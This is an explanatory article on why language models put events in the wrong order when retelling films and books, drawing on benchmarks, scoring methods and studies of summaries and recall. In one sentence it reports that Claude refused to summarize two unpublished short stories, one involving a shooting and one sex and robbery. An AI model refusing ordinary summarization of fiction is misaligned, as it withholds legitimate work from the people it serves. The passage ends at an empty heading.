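# Why language models lose the order of events when they retell a film or story

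## What retelling a story in order requires

A large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text, can retell a film or novel on request. Its retelling may include the right characters and most of the right events but put the events in the wrong order, or present one event as the cause of another that came before it. Retelling a story in order takes several abilities, and each can fail while the others work. The model has to recall the events, and it needs order memory, the ability to tell which of two recalled events came first. It also has to distinguish sequence from cause, keep the facts of the story consistent with one another, and revise its account sensibly when someone corrects it.

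### Story order, telling order and cause

Story order is the order in which events happen in the story's world, and telling order is the order in which a film or text presents them. Flashbacks make the two differ, and in some films they differ almost completely. Kinolab's *Film Language Tag* for plot, part of an online collection of annotated film clips, gives the example of Christopher Nolan's *Memento* (2000), which plays its story in reverse, so viewers can reconstruct it only after the film ends.

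Scholars of narrative have used this distinction since the Russian formalists of the early twentieth century, but they use different terms for it. Ribó, in *Prose Fiction*, an open textbook, calls the chronological sequence the "story" and its arrangement by a narrator the "plot". The entry *Time* in the Living Handbook of Narratology, an online reference work, uses "story time" and "discourse time", and the formalists used *fabula* and *sjuzhet*. In everyday English "plot" can mean either, so a user who asks a model for "the plot of *Memento* in order" has not specified whether the events should be in chronological order or in the order the film shows them.

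Cause is a third relation. Ribó quotes the novelist E. M. Forster, who treats "The king died, and then the queen died" as only a sequence and says that adding that she died of grief supplies a cause. A cause must come before its effect, so anyone who knows that the queen died of grief for the king also knows that he died first. Someone who knows only that he died first can't infer that grief killed her, because she may have died of something else.

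*NARRABENCH* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025) lists order and causality as separate aspects of understanding a narrative. It classes questions of order as having a single correct answer and questions of causality as open to interpretation, which makes causal errors harder to score. The paper surveys 78 benchmarks (standard tests for models) and estimates that existing tests capture only 27% of narrative tasks well. It also finds that narrative events are nearly absent from current evaluations. Some of the best-controlled evidence on ordering comes from lists of historical events rather than stories.

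People rely heavily on causal links when they retell a story. In *Causal and Chronological Relationships Predict Memory Organization for Nonlinear Narratives* (Antony, Lozano and colleagues, 2024), participants watched *Memento* under different instructions and in different presentation orders, then recalled it. As they moved from one scene to the next, they followed causal links and story order more than viewing order or the similarity between scenes. This held even when the researchers asked them to recall the film in the order presented, though viewing order still had a weak influence. Causal links also help people remember events at all. *Predicting memory from the network structure of naturalistic events* found that people better remembered film events with stronger causal connections to other events. People are therefore more likely to forget an event that has no causes or effects in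 the story, and they have less information to help them place it in order.

### A plot of six events

An invented plot makes the point concrete. In story order, its events are:

- (A) Ana hides a letter in a desk.
- (B) Ben gets a promotion.
- (C) Ben sells the desk.
- (D) Carla, the buyer, finds the letter.
- (E) Carla blackmails Ana.
- (F) Ana confesses to Ben.

Six events can be arranged in 720 different orders, and common sense rules out nearly all of them. Ana has to hide the letter before the desk leaves the house. Carla cannot find it until she has the desk, and she has nothing to blackmail Ana with until she finds it. The confession is a little harder to place because Ana could confess at any time, but the blackmail would lose most of its force if Ben already knew. This puts five of the events in the order A, C, D, E, F.

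Ben's promotion could come first, last or in any of the four gaps in that chain, and the plot would make equally good sense. Reasoning reduces the 720 possible orders to six, but choosing among the six requires remembering the film or checking it. A model that doesn't remember the order of events in this film could therefore produce a nearly correct retelling from general knowledge of letters, desks and blackmail. It might also justify where it puts the promotion with a link that the plot doesn't support, for instance that Ben sold the desk because the promotion came with a new office.

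A retelling of this plot can contain five kinds of error. An omission leaves out an event, and the promotion is the easiest to omit. An invention adds an event, such as a burglary in which the desk disappears. A misplacement moves an event, such as putting Ben's promotion after the sale. A wrong attribution gives an event to the wrong character, such as having Ben find the letter instead of Carla. A reversed cause turns an effect into a cause. For example, Carla buys the desk to blackmail Ana in the retelling, but in the original she thinks of blackmail only because she bought the desk and found the letter.

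### Scoring an order

Researchers often score misplacement with Kendall's tau, a number from -1 to 1 for how far two orderings agree. The calculation takes every possible pair of events and checks whether both orderings put the same one first:

tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Six events form 15 pairs. If a retelling swaps B and C, one pair disagrees and 14 agree, so tau is still high at (14 − 1)/15, or about 0.87. If the retelling moves F to the front, F comes before five events that it should follow, and tau drops to (10 − 5)/15, or about 0.33.

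| Order in the retelling | Agreeing pairs | Disagreeing pairs | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D E F | 15 | 0 | 1.00 |
| A C B D E F | 14 | 1 | 0.87 |
| A C D E F B | 11 | 4 | 0.47 |
| F A B C D E | 10 | 5 | 0.33 |
| F E D C B A | 0 | 15 | −1.00 |

The row that starts with F may not be a mistake. If a film opened with Ana's confession and showed everything else in flashback, F A B C D E would be its telling order. The same retelling would score 1.00 against the telling order and 0.33 against the story order, so the score is meaningful only if the tester first chooses which order to compare against.

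A high tau can also come from reasoning alone. A model that worked out the chain and then inserted B at random would average about 0.76, though it would get the exact order only one time in six. Tau also covers only events that appear in both lists, so a retelling with just A, D and F would score 1.00 with half the events missing. Wrong attributions don't affect the score, nor do false reasons given for correctly placed events.

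For these reasons, a careful test uses more than one measure. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, gave models shuffled lists of twentieth-century events to sort, and reported both tau and the share of lists in exactly the right order. They first asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for the year of each event in a separate query and kept only the events it dated correctly, so any remaining errors were in ordering rather than in knowledge of the dates. GPT-4.1 ordered two events correctly every time, but it got only 45% of five-event lists, 10% of ten-event lists and none of the twenty-event lists exactly right. Tau was almost the same for lists of five, ten and twenty events, at 0.88, 0.88 and 0.87.

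Those figures are easy to misread because the same tau means more mistakes in a longer list. A tau of 0.87 meant a single swap for six events, but for twenty events, which form 190 pairs, it means about 12 pairs are in the wrong order.

When Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman had GPT-4.1 sort lists of United States presidents, the model also dropped at least one name in 42 of 200 trials and added a president who was not on the list in 64. The missing names tended to be early presidents such as James K. Polk, and the additions tended to be recent ones such as Barack Obama. The researchers excluded these names when they computed tau and counted them separately.

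### Why length matters

Exact answers become less common as the number of events grows, partly because each event adds another chance of error. If a model places each event correctly with probability 0.98, independently of the others, it has about a 67% chance (0.98^20) of placing all 20 events correctly. The chance falls to 36% for 50 events and 13% for 100.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how long a task can grow before the chance of success falls below s, the lowest rate the user will accept. If p is the chance of getting one step right, that length is roughly ln(s)/ln(p). With p at 0.98, the chance of a flawless list falls below one half at 35 events. With p at 0.99, it does so at 69, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length a model can manage.

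Sinha and colleagues present this as an illustration, and its assumption of independence does not fit a retelling. One reason is that when one event is out of place, the event that takes its position is out of place too.

Some events are also harder to place than others. In the plot about the letter, the chain from A to F is easy to put in order, and most of the risk comes from B. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes a similar argument about all text that models generate. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The paper argues that a small share of key tokens carries the long-range connections, while grammar and the preceding text almost entirely determine the rest. It also notes that later tokens routinely correct earlier ones. Both points make a long output more reliable than multiplication suggests.

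Other evidence points in the opposite direction, because one error can make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed neither outside knowledge nor planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by the fifteenth turn, even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, answering without intermediate reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

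The researchers then changed the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of its totals were wrong. Even with no errors in the record, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, which they attributed to length. Accuracy fell further as they added errors, including in larger models of the same kind. Models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not show this further drop.

How far this applies to retelling a story depends on what each step requires. In its later experiments, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that a counter the model wrote out and raised by one each time stayed accurate where the running total had failed. The paper attributes the difference to the lookup and two-digit addition that each total required. One mistake in a retelling could plausibly lead to another, even though retelling involves no arithmetic. For example, if a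 model has written that Carla blackmails Ana before Ben sells the desk, it still has to explain how Carla got the letter, and it might invent a burglary to do so.

### Weights, context, search and thinking time

A model writes one token at a time. At each step it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. The model does not have to lay out the whole sequence of events before it starts writing. If it has already described the sale when it reaches the promotion, which happened first, it cannot go back and insert the promotion. It can still correct the order by saying that the promotion had come earlier, or it can wrongly narrate the promotion as the next event.

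A language model can draw on two stores of information when it retells a story. The weights are numbers set by training, and they hold whatever the model can recall without seeing a text. The context is the text available to the model while it answers, including the conversation so far. A question about a film tests recall from the weights if nothing is attached, but it mainly tests reading if the user pastes in the screenplay.

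When a model searches the web, the text of the pages it finds goes into its context, and its weights don't change. A page may show where Ben's promotion falls in the order of events. But the search can also return a review that opens with the blackmail and fills in the earlier events afterwards, and the model then has to work out the order of events from yet another order of telling.

Researchers use this division to test one ability at a time. Sinha and colleagues put their dictionary into the context so that the results wouldn't depend on what the models remembered. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman supplied no documents and tested what the models could do from their weights alone.

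Thinking time is the text a model generates before its answer, together with the computation this takes. The text goes into the context, so the model can list events, compare them and discard a false start before it answers. When Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman allowed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet up to 5,000 tokens of thinking, it put the presidents in the correct order at every list length, up to the full set of 43. OpenAI's GPT-5 did the same at medium and high reasoning effort. At minimal effort, it failed more often as the lists grew, much as GPT-4.1 had.

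The two researchers do not know what happens inside the models, but a sample of Claude's thinking text suggested a method. The model wrote out the presidents' terms of office and marked the names that were not on the list before giving its order. That method works because every president comes with dates. With plenty of thinking time, a model could rebuild the chain from the hidden letter to the confession by working out what each event requires. To place Ben's promotion, which has no date, it would still need a memory of the film or a text that describes it.

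## Errors found in models' retellings of films, episodes and books

Writers, readers and companies have checked what models write about films, television episodes and books. Most of these checks were for factual errors of any kind, and few recorded whether the events were in the right order. There is good evidence that models make mistakes when they retell stories, but much less evidence about misplaced events.

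### Small errors in an account of *Working Girl*

In his blog post *Rewinder*, Mike Caulfield describes a prompt he wrote for fact-checking AI answers about films, and goes through the errors in one answer about *Working Girl* (1988) one by one. The post probably dates from late 2025, since he recommends running the prompt on Claude Opus 4.5 or ChatGPT 5.1.

In the film, Tess McGill has an idea for a business deal. While she is housesitting for her boss, Katharine, she finds voice notes which reveal that Katharine has started to pursue the idea and wants to cut her out. Tess then pretends to be an executive and takes the idea to Jack Trainer, Harrison Ford's character. The AI answer followed roughly this plot, with four errors:

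| In the AI answer | In the film | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Tess minds the office | Tess is housesitting | Invention |
| Tess finds the proposal in preparation | Tess finds voice notes about the idea | Invention |
| Tess impersonates Katharine | Tess poses as an executive under her own name | Invention |
| Katharine is already pursuing the proposal with Trainer | Katharine only intends to contact Trainer, and Tess is the one who does | Wrong attribution and misplacement |

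Only the error about Trainer affects the order of events. In the film, Tess finds the voice notes before anyone approaches Trainer about the idea, while in the model's answer Katharine is working with him before Tess finds anything. But the model may have had no record of who approached Trainer, in which case the wrong order resulted from a missing fact.

Caulfield argues that the plot wouldn't work if any of these errors were true. The impersonation is the clearest case, because if Tess made the deal as Katharine, the credit would go to the person who is trying to take it from her. If Katharine were already pursuing the proposal with Trainer, Tess could not bring it to him as her own new idea. The argument is weaker for the voice notes, because Tess could have learned much the same thing from a draft proposal without her name on it. Still, a model could have found reasons to doubt the impersonation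 by working through the consequences, even if it remembered little of the film.

People can miss these errors too. Caulfield expects that someone who saw *Working Girl* long ago would think the answer was good, because each error is close to what they would vaguely remember. He attributes the errors partly to the influence of more typical plots.

This is one answer about one film, and Caulfield chose it because it was wrong, so it can't show how often models make such errors. He does write that the free versions of chatbots make them "all the time" when discussing films.

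### An invented scene in *The Mummy*

Caulfield contrasts these small errors with an answer from AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results. He had asked about a scene in *The Mummy* in which Brendan Fraser's character enters a dark treasure room and shoots a mirror. The shot swings the mirror so that it catches a beam of sunlight, and a series of reflections lights up the room. AI Overview described the shot as part of an elaborate trick involving vampires, illusions and a shotgun.

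This case provides no evidence about order, because the model replaced the scene instead of rearranging its events. The error is also much easier to spot than those about *Working Girl*, since anyone who remembers the film knows it has no vampires. Caulfield adds that he no longer sees many inventions on this scale.

He also checked an answer about a fire that Evelyn and Jonathan put out in *The Mummy*. The answer described the fire as an accident, although a character set it on purpose, and wrongly credited that character with putting it out. It also turned a small candle into a candelabra. The candelabra makes little difference to the story, but a reader who believed the answer would be wrong about why the fire started.

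Caulfield's prompt has a model do the checking, so his lists of errors could include the model's own mistakes. But he knows the films well enough to explain the main errors himself, so his account of *Working Girl* carries more weight than an automatic score would. His examples and other individual cases, such as the novelist Margaret Atwood's exchange with Claude about an episode of *Father Brown*, may not be typical, because people tend to publish the answers that go wrong.

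### A test of 2,600 films and shows without search

Gracenote, a division of the ratings company Nielsen that sells data about films and television, ran a larger test. Its *Ungrounded LLM fabricates every detail for nearly 1 in 5* (2026) compared a model's answers about 2,600 popular titles in 13 countries with the company's own data. "Ungrounded" means that the model had no search or database and had to answer from its weights. It supplied details such as each title's description, actors, genres, release year and running time.

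For 506 titles, or 19.5% of the total, the model invented every detail that Gracenote measured, including the actors and genres as well as the plot.

PPC Land's *Gracenote data shows AI hallucinates 1 in 5 streaming titles completely* (2026) identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 4.0, which Anthropic released in May 2025, so it was about a year old when the test was new in June 2026. For each country, Gracenote used the 100 most popular films and one episode from each of the 100 most popular shows. The share of titles for which the model invented every detail ranged from 9.7% in Germany to 28.3% in the Netherlands.

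Some of the failures occurred because the film was too new. The model had no information about *GOAT*, a successful animated film from 2026, and replied that it had none when asked. According to PPC Land, the rate of complete invention in the United States was 21.5% overall but 12% for titles released before 2025. A model can't be expected to reproduce the order of events in a film released after its training, so these cases show only missing facts.

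In other cases, the model confused works with the same or similar titles. It gave the right year for *Heel*, a 2025 thriller about a couple who kidnap a young criminal, but took the description, cast and genre from *Heels*, an older drama series. It also gave the 2024 horror film *Trucker* the plot and cast of a 2008 film with the same name. Such an answer could put events in a sensible order and still be useless, because the events belong to another story.

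The model was less accurate on actors than on genres. It named the correct main actor for only 53% of the top 100 films in the United States, while its accuracy on genres ranged from 73% to 86% across the 13 countries. A model can often guess that a film is a thriller, but not who was in it. Ben's promotion in the plot about the letter is similarly hard to place, because nothing else in the story determines where it belongs.

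Gracenote has a commercial interest in these results because it sells the data it used as the correct answers, along with a service that connects models to that data. The Desk's *Gracenote* (2026) also reports that the company has sued at least one AI developer for allegedly training on Gracenote's data without a license. This is no reason to dismiss the test, since errors such as the cast of *Heel* are easy to confirm independently. But Gracenote chose the condition in which its product is most useful. Gracenote's *Plot holes in AI* says that the models businesses license have no outside sources of information, unlike popular chatbots such as ChatGPT. The 19.5% figure therefore doesn't show how often a chatbot with search will invent an entire film.

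### Descriptions of the wrong episode

A second test in Gracenote's *Can AI find the right TV episode?* (2026) came closer to measuring the order of events than the main test, which didn't measure it. Gracenote gave a model without search the name of a show, a season number and an episode number, and asked about that episode. The test covered 100 popular episodes in each of the 13 countries.

The model had no information about 604 of the 1,300 episodes. For the American episodes, its descriptions averaged 27% accuracy, compared with 69% for the top American films and shows. It often described a different episode of the right series. When Gracenote asked about the sixth episode of the second season of *Stranger Things*, the answer combined events from several episodes.

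An episode's number gives its place in the order a series is told. A model that describes the fourth episode when asked for the sixth has recalled events that do happen in the series but put them in the wrong place, so these answers look more like errors of order than anything in the test of films.

These errors still don't show that the model had no memory of the order of events. It may be able to put two events from *Stranger Things* in order without being able to give the episode number of either. Many viewers are in the same position, and Gracenote acknowledges that people rarely search for episodes by number. A better test would have asked which of two events in the series came first.

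### Short stories judged by their authors

A model may have seen many summaries of a famous film or novel during training. *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by using 25 short stories that their nine writers had never published online. Three models from 2023 (GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2) summarized the stories, and the writers judged the summaries of their own work. Unlike in Gracenote's test, the models had the text in their context, so the study tested reading rather than recall from training.

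All three models made mistakes about the story in more than half of their summaries. The writers rated 44% of GPT-4's summaries as completely faithful, along with 30% of Claude's and 8% of Llama 2's. Llama 2 was at a disadvantage because the longer stories didn't fit in its context, so it had to summarize them in pieces and then summarize the summaries. Claude refused to summarize two stories, one about a shooting and one involving sex and robbery, and the researchers left these out of its results.

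Seven of the writers also marked individual errors. They found 104 errors of faithfulness:

| What the summary got wrong | Errors |
|---|---|
| What a character did | 39 |
| What a character felt or thought | 23 |
| Who a character was | 18 |
| Why something happened, or what resulted from it | 15 |
| Where or when something happened, or other details of the setting | 9 |

The writers had no separate category for the order of events. Errors about when something happened were in the same category as errors about places and other details of the setting, so that category's total of nine is not a count of misplaced events.

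Omissions can also obscure why events in a story happen. In one story, the narrator desperately needs money, but Claude's summary left out the medical crisis that had put her in debt. In another, the narrator's remark that the cold had settled into them was meant to imply that they died on a mountain summit. The summary replaced the death with a decision to stay there.

Subbiah and colleagues found no clear evidence that flashbacks make stories harder to summarize, although they had expected this. Seven of their 25 stories had flashbacks. On a scale from 1 to 4, GPT-4's summaries averaged 3.61 for these stories and 3.29 for linear ones, while Claude's averaged 3.32 and 3.05. Llama 2's did slightly worse with flashbacks, averaging 2.50 against 2.56. All three models averaged lower on stories with unreliable narrators.

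The study suggests that flashbacks didn't ruin summaries in general, at least when the story was short and the model could read all of it. It doesn't show that the models understood scrambled timelines. Each average combined ratings for coverage, faithfulness, coherence and analysis, so a summary with good analysis could score well even if it misplaced an event. Seven stories are also too few to detect a moderate difference.

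### Complaints about chronology in book summaries

*FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence about order. The researchers recruited 14 readers who had already read one or more recent books for pleasure, and had five models summarize 26 of those books. GPT-4 then broke the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers judged whether each claim was true to the book and commented on each summary's list of claims. The researchers instructed them to mention errors of chronology and major omissions.

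The readers complained about chronology in summaries from every model:

| Model | Longest piece of text summarized at once (tokens) | Claims rated faithful | Summaries with complaints about chronology | Summaries with complaints about omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 91% | 33% | 52% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 78% | 36% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78% | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 72% | 50% | 85% |
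| Mixtral | 2,048 | 69% | 62% | 65% |

Readers rated about nine in ten of Claude 3 Opus's claims as faithful, yet they complained about chronology in a third of its summaries. Both results are possible because a claim about one event may be correct wherever it appears in a summary. In the plot about the letter, Ben gets a promotion and sells the desk, and both statements stay true if a summary puts them in the wrong order. Checking claims one at a time can therefore miss events that are out of order.

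The way the models produced the summaries explains some of the errors. The books averaged about 121,000 tokens, so a model that took 2,048 at a time had to split a typical book into about 60 pieces. It summarized each piece, then merged neighboring summaries in pairs until one remained. Each merge was another chance to put something in the wrong place. The two models that worked with much longer pieces received fewer complaints, but piece length may not account for the whole difference, since the models themselves also differed. Merging can't explain every error, because Claude 3 Opus could take in most of the books whole.

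These percentages are also limited as a measure of ordering errors. A complaint could concern one misplaced event or many, and usually only one person judged each book. The instructions didn't specify whether "chronology" meant the order in which events happened or the order in which the book told them, so a reader might have objected to a summary that moved flashbacks to where they happened in time. GPT-4 could also have introduced errors when it extracted the claims, but Kim and colleagues checked 20 summaries and found that the details it had dropped had not led to any complaints about chronology.

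The researchers examined 205 of the unfaithful claims more closely and found that 11.2% concerned cause and effect. According to one summary, a character became a murder suspect because the murders were so meticulous, but in the book he was a suspect because he had abused his former girlfriend. Another summary described a largely linear book as non-linear and full of flashbacks. A summary can misdescribe the order in which a book tells its events even when it puts those events in the right sequence.

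### What newer tests measure

The models in *FABLES* date from 2023 and early 2024, and no comparable count of chronology errors appears to exist for current models. *LongNovel* (2026) tests some newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the related task of judging whether a summary is consistent with a long passage of fiction. The passages come from 29 Chinese novels and from English books, and range from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens.

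The benchmark's eight error types include errors of time and errors of cause, and the paper reports that the benchmark is still challenging. But it can't show how often current models misplace events in their own retellings. The researchers inserted many of the errors so that all eight types would be well represented, and the errors that arose naturally came from older or smaller models such as GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. Recognizing a misplaced event in someone else's summary is also a different task from putting events in order while writing one.

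Tests of lists have separated wrong order from missing facts more thoroughly. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman counted the presidents that GPT-4.1 left out separately from those it misplaced. This mattered most for lists of 25 or 30 names, where the model omitted at least one name in more than half of trials. Counting missing names as misplaced would have made the model's ordering seem to get much worse as the lists grew.

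None of the checks of films separated missing facts from errors of order. The error about Trainer in *Working Girl* may reflect a missing fact, and Gracenote did not test whether its model could put the events it recalled in order. *FABLES* comes closest, because many of the claims in its summaries were true, but its readers did not record which events were out of order.

Standard benchmarks don't fill this gap either. Hamilton and colleagues surveyed 78 benchmarks and found that 39 had no available data. Only ten of the rest closely matched one of the tasks they list as necessary for understanding a narrative. They identified four usable benchmarks for the order of events in time (TRaVelER, ToT, MAVEN-ERE and TRAM) and none for events or causality. None of the four tests whether a model can retell a film or novel from memory.

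A test that separated ordering errors from other errors would need a list of the film's events in both the order they happen and the order the film shows them. The tester would first ask the model about each event separately. The tester could then score the order of only the events the model described correctly, and count omissions, inventions and false causes separately. Repeating the test with the screenplay in the context would show how much of the problem comes from poor recall of the film.

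## What a model's weights keep of a story's order

When a model retells a film without search or an attached screenplay, all its information about the film comes from its weights. The order of events may have been missing from the training texts, or training may not have preserved it in a form the model can use.

### What there is to read about a film

A language model mostly learns about films from what people write about them, such as reviews, plot summaries and fan discussions. These texts leave out much of the information needed to retell a film's events in order.

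Reviews tend to avoid spoilers. In *Claude, you are a cutie-pie!*, Atwood (2026) describes trying to find out who the murderer was in "The Crackpot of the Empire", a 2016 episode of the detective series *Father Brown*. She found the internet "opaque" about the culprit and the motive, and guessed that people weren't allowed to post spoilers. She then asked the free version of Claude, which named Uncle Mirth, a ventriloquist whom the real murderer had framed. Deccan Chronicle's *Margaret Atwood Slams AI, Says It's Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2026) reports that she later spoke at a literary festival in Porto, where she used the exchange to explain her wider doubts about AI.

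The last scenes of a detective story reveal what happened first, so a text that stops before the solution leaves out the earliest events as well as the final scenes. When Claude searched again later in the conversation, it reported one such event, that the murderer's family had disowned his mother long before the killings.

Atwood's guess can only be part of the explanation, though, because someone had published the answer online. She eventually found it there, and so did Claude. Claude could also search the web throughout, so the conversation doesn't show what its weights contained.

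Plot summaries usually include the ending, but they compress the story. A one-line summary of the plot about the letter might read "Carla blackmails Ana over a letter she found in a desk that Ben had sold." This sentence mentions the blackmail, then the discovery, then the sale, the reverse of story order. A reader can recover the order from the grammar. But the summary omits the promotion, and a model could train on a hundred summaries like this one without learning where it falls in the story.

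Subtitle files have the opposite problem. In *Caption Files and Attribution Reversal in LLMs*, Caulfield examines an error about *Mogambo*, a film with Clark Gable and Ava Gardner. He gave Google's AI Overview one of Gable's lines, a warning that an animal would bite someone's finger off. The answer attributed the line to Gardner and said the animal was a panther, when it was a chimpanzee. Gable's character owns the animals and Gardner's has just arrived from New York, so she has no reason to warn him.

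Caulfield then checked which pages his fact-checking program found when he searched for a line from just after the warning. One came from a site that hosts subtitle files. Such a file lists every line with its timing but doesn't name the speakers, describe any action or mark where scenes begin. He argues that for many films this is the most detailed account online, and that a model has to guess the rest. That would explain why his program could work out the minute a scene occurred but then set it in a military fort instead of a church.

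Caulfield's explanation is plausible, but he did not see what text AI Overview had used. He inspected his own program's search results for a neighboring line. His example also concerns files found by search, but subtitles can reach a model's weights through training too. *The Pile*, a public collection of training text from 2020, includes a large set of them.

A subtitle file is a better source for the order of events than most because it gives all the dialogue, with times, in the order the film presents it. But it omits events without dialogue. If Ana hides the letter in silence, the file contains nothing about the letter until someone mentions it.

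### Book-SORT: which passage came first?

A better source might not solve the problem. In *Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2024) tested how well models that have had access to a book's text know its order. They showed a model two passages from the book and asked which came first.

Their dataset, Book-SORT, has about 36,000 pairs of passages from nine books that average 72,700 words. Each passage is 20 or 50 words long, and the two passages in a pair are up to 16,000 words apart. The researchers chose books that had recently entered the public domain in the United States, to reduce the chance that models had trained on them. They also balanced the answers so that guessing would score 50%.

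They first tested the models without giving them any of the text. This showed how far a model could get by reasoning about the passages, for instance by assuming that lunch comes before dinner. No model reached 60%. The researchers then provided the books in several ways:

| Access to the book | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49–57% |
| An excerpt of up to 2,500 words in the context, containing both passages | 77–95% for all but one model |
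| Further training on the book | No clear change |
| Two excerpts found by a search program | 55–67% |
| The right two excerpts, in book order (Llama 3 8B) | About 90% |

Most importantly, Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 93% when an excerpt containing both passages was in its context, but further training on the books didn't improve its answers to the same kind of question without the text. Mistral 7B, the other model the researchers trained this way, didn't improve either. Training on the full text gave no substantial advantage over the controls, which were copies of the models trained without the books or with only summaries of them.

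One possible reason is that the researchers had to cut the books into 5,000-word pieces for training. Passages from different pieces never appeared in the same training text, so nothing in either piece showed which came first. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because more than half of the pairs in the dataset are less than 2,500 words apart, and most of those would have fallen within one piece.

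Pink and colleagues conclude that the weights of current models support memory for facts but not episodic memory, which ties an event to when and where it happened. This is a broad conclusion to draw from two small 2024 models and one training method. These models also saw the books only in a short round of extra training, whereas a famous novel appears in training data many times, along with quotations and discussions of it. The experiment shows that a model can train on a book without gaining usable memory of its order, but not that this always happens.

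### How human readers did

The researchers also tested 155 people who had finished one of the nine books, Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, an average of 7.5 days earlier. They recruited the participants through Goodreads, a website for readers. The participants could not look anything up.

They chose the right passage 64% of the time when the passages were 50 words long and 56% when they were 20 words long. Accuracy on the longer passages rose to 76% when the two were more than 25,000 words apart. This is the distance effect, the finding that people judge order more accurately when two events lie further apart. Models with an excerpt in their context showed the same effect.

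These scores are lower than one might expect from people who had just read a detective novel. A 20-word passage may be small talk that could come from almost anywhere in the book, and readers don't normally try to remember where such lines occur. They would presumably do better at ordering major events, such as the murder and the inquest.

The readers judged some pairs that were much further apart than any the models saw, and distance made the task easier, so their 64% can't be compared directly with the trained model's score of about 52%. The human result does show that someone can read a book once, in the ordinary way, and remember some of its order.

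### Why retrieved excerpts lose their order

Search puts the text in the model's context, so the model doesn't have to rely on its weights. This helped very little in Book-SORT because of how the search program worked.

The program divided each book into passages of about 183 words and converted each passage into a list of numbers that represented its meaning. It converted each question the same way, found the two passages with the most similar numbers, and put them into the model's context with the most similar one first. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, and many products that connect a model to a set of documents use some version of it.

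This process doesn't preserve a passage's place in the book. Suppose the book is a novel about Ana's letter, and the question is whether the promotion came before the sale of the desk. The program finds a passage about each event and puts the sale first because that passage's wording is closer to the question. The model has two accurate excerpts in an arbitrary order, without the pages between them. If it treats the order of the excerpts as their order in the book, it will be wrong about half the time.

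When the researchers took only the cases in which the program had found the right passages, and presented those passages in book order, Llama 3 8B scored about 90%, better than much larger models. This shows that even a small model can answer correctly when it receives both passages in sequence. Because the figure leaves out the failed searches, it doesn't show how much of the original loss came from scrambled order and how much from missing passages.

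### Stories split across documents

Most of what a model learns about a film comes from many separate texts. For example, a review describes the opening, a fan discusses a blackmail scene, and a recap covers a confession. To retell the film, the model has to combine information from these texts.

*EpiK-Eval* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models can do this with facts from their training. The researchers generated 1,800 very short stories from templates. In one, Alice goes for a walk in the morning, makes a phone call at noon, makes tea in the afternoon and reads a book in the evening. They trained one copy of each model on whole stories and another on the same stories cut into single sentences, each under a title with a part number such as "Part 2/3". Both copies then answered questions without seeing the text.

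Several of the 18 question types were about order, such as whether Alice reads a book between her walk and her tea. A model had to recite the whole story before answering, and its answer counted as correct only if the recitation, any reasoning and the conclusion all matched the expected text. This let the researchers see which stage had failed.

Models trained on whole stories did much better than models trained on the separate sentences, and nearly all of the difference came from how well they recited the stories. When a model trained on separate sentences recited a story correctly, it reasoned about the story at least as well as a model trained on whole stories. The main problem for models trained on separate sentences was that they recited sentences that didn't belong to the story, even though their error rate on the training texts was never above 0.2%.

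The models could therefore have every piece of a story in their weights, with each piece's number in its title, and still fail to put the story back together. Prato and colleagues blame training, which rewards a model for predicting the next word within a text. If the first and third parts of Alice's day never appear together, the first does little to help the model predict the third, so the model can predict each text well without learning how the texts are connected.

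This doesn't mean that models always fail to combine documents. The models in the experiment had at most about three billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), and results improved with size. The researchers estimated that a model would need 172 billion parameters to do as well on the split stories as one with 80 million did on the whole stories, though this extends the trend far beyond the sizes they tested. Unlike Alice's day, a film usually has at least one document that tells its whole plot from beginning to end. The risk should be greatest for minor events like the promotion, which appear in scattered discussions but not in the standard summary.

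### Facts learned in one direction

Even within a single text, a model may learn a connection in only one direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) called this *The Reversal Curse*. They trained models on invented statements, such as one that names a fictional composer and then his work. The models could give the work when asked about the composer, but when asked who composed the work, they were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

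The researchers found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Many web pages start with Tom Cruise and mention his mother, but few start with his mother. Models could easily reverse a statement when it was in their context instead of their training data.

These experiments concern names and descriptions, so they don't directly measure order in stories. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) came closer in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2*, where they found that GPT-4 could often supply the sentence after a given one in *Pride and Prejudice*, but almost never the one before it. A model with this limitation may know that the blackmail follows the discovery of the letter but still answer poorly when asked what happened just before the blackmail.

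Later work shows that the limitation depends on the training data. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on ordinary text and on the same text in reverse, which largely removed the problem in their tests. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues had a model write out what followed from its training texts, including reversed statements. Adding these conclusions to the training data also helped. An ordinary model still can't necessarily reverse what it has read. But a popular film is described so often that some descriptions probably mention its events in each direction, so the problem should matter most for obscure films and small events.

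### Sorting events that a model can date

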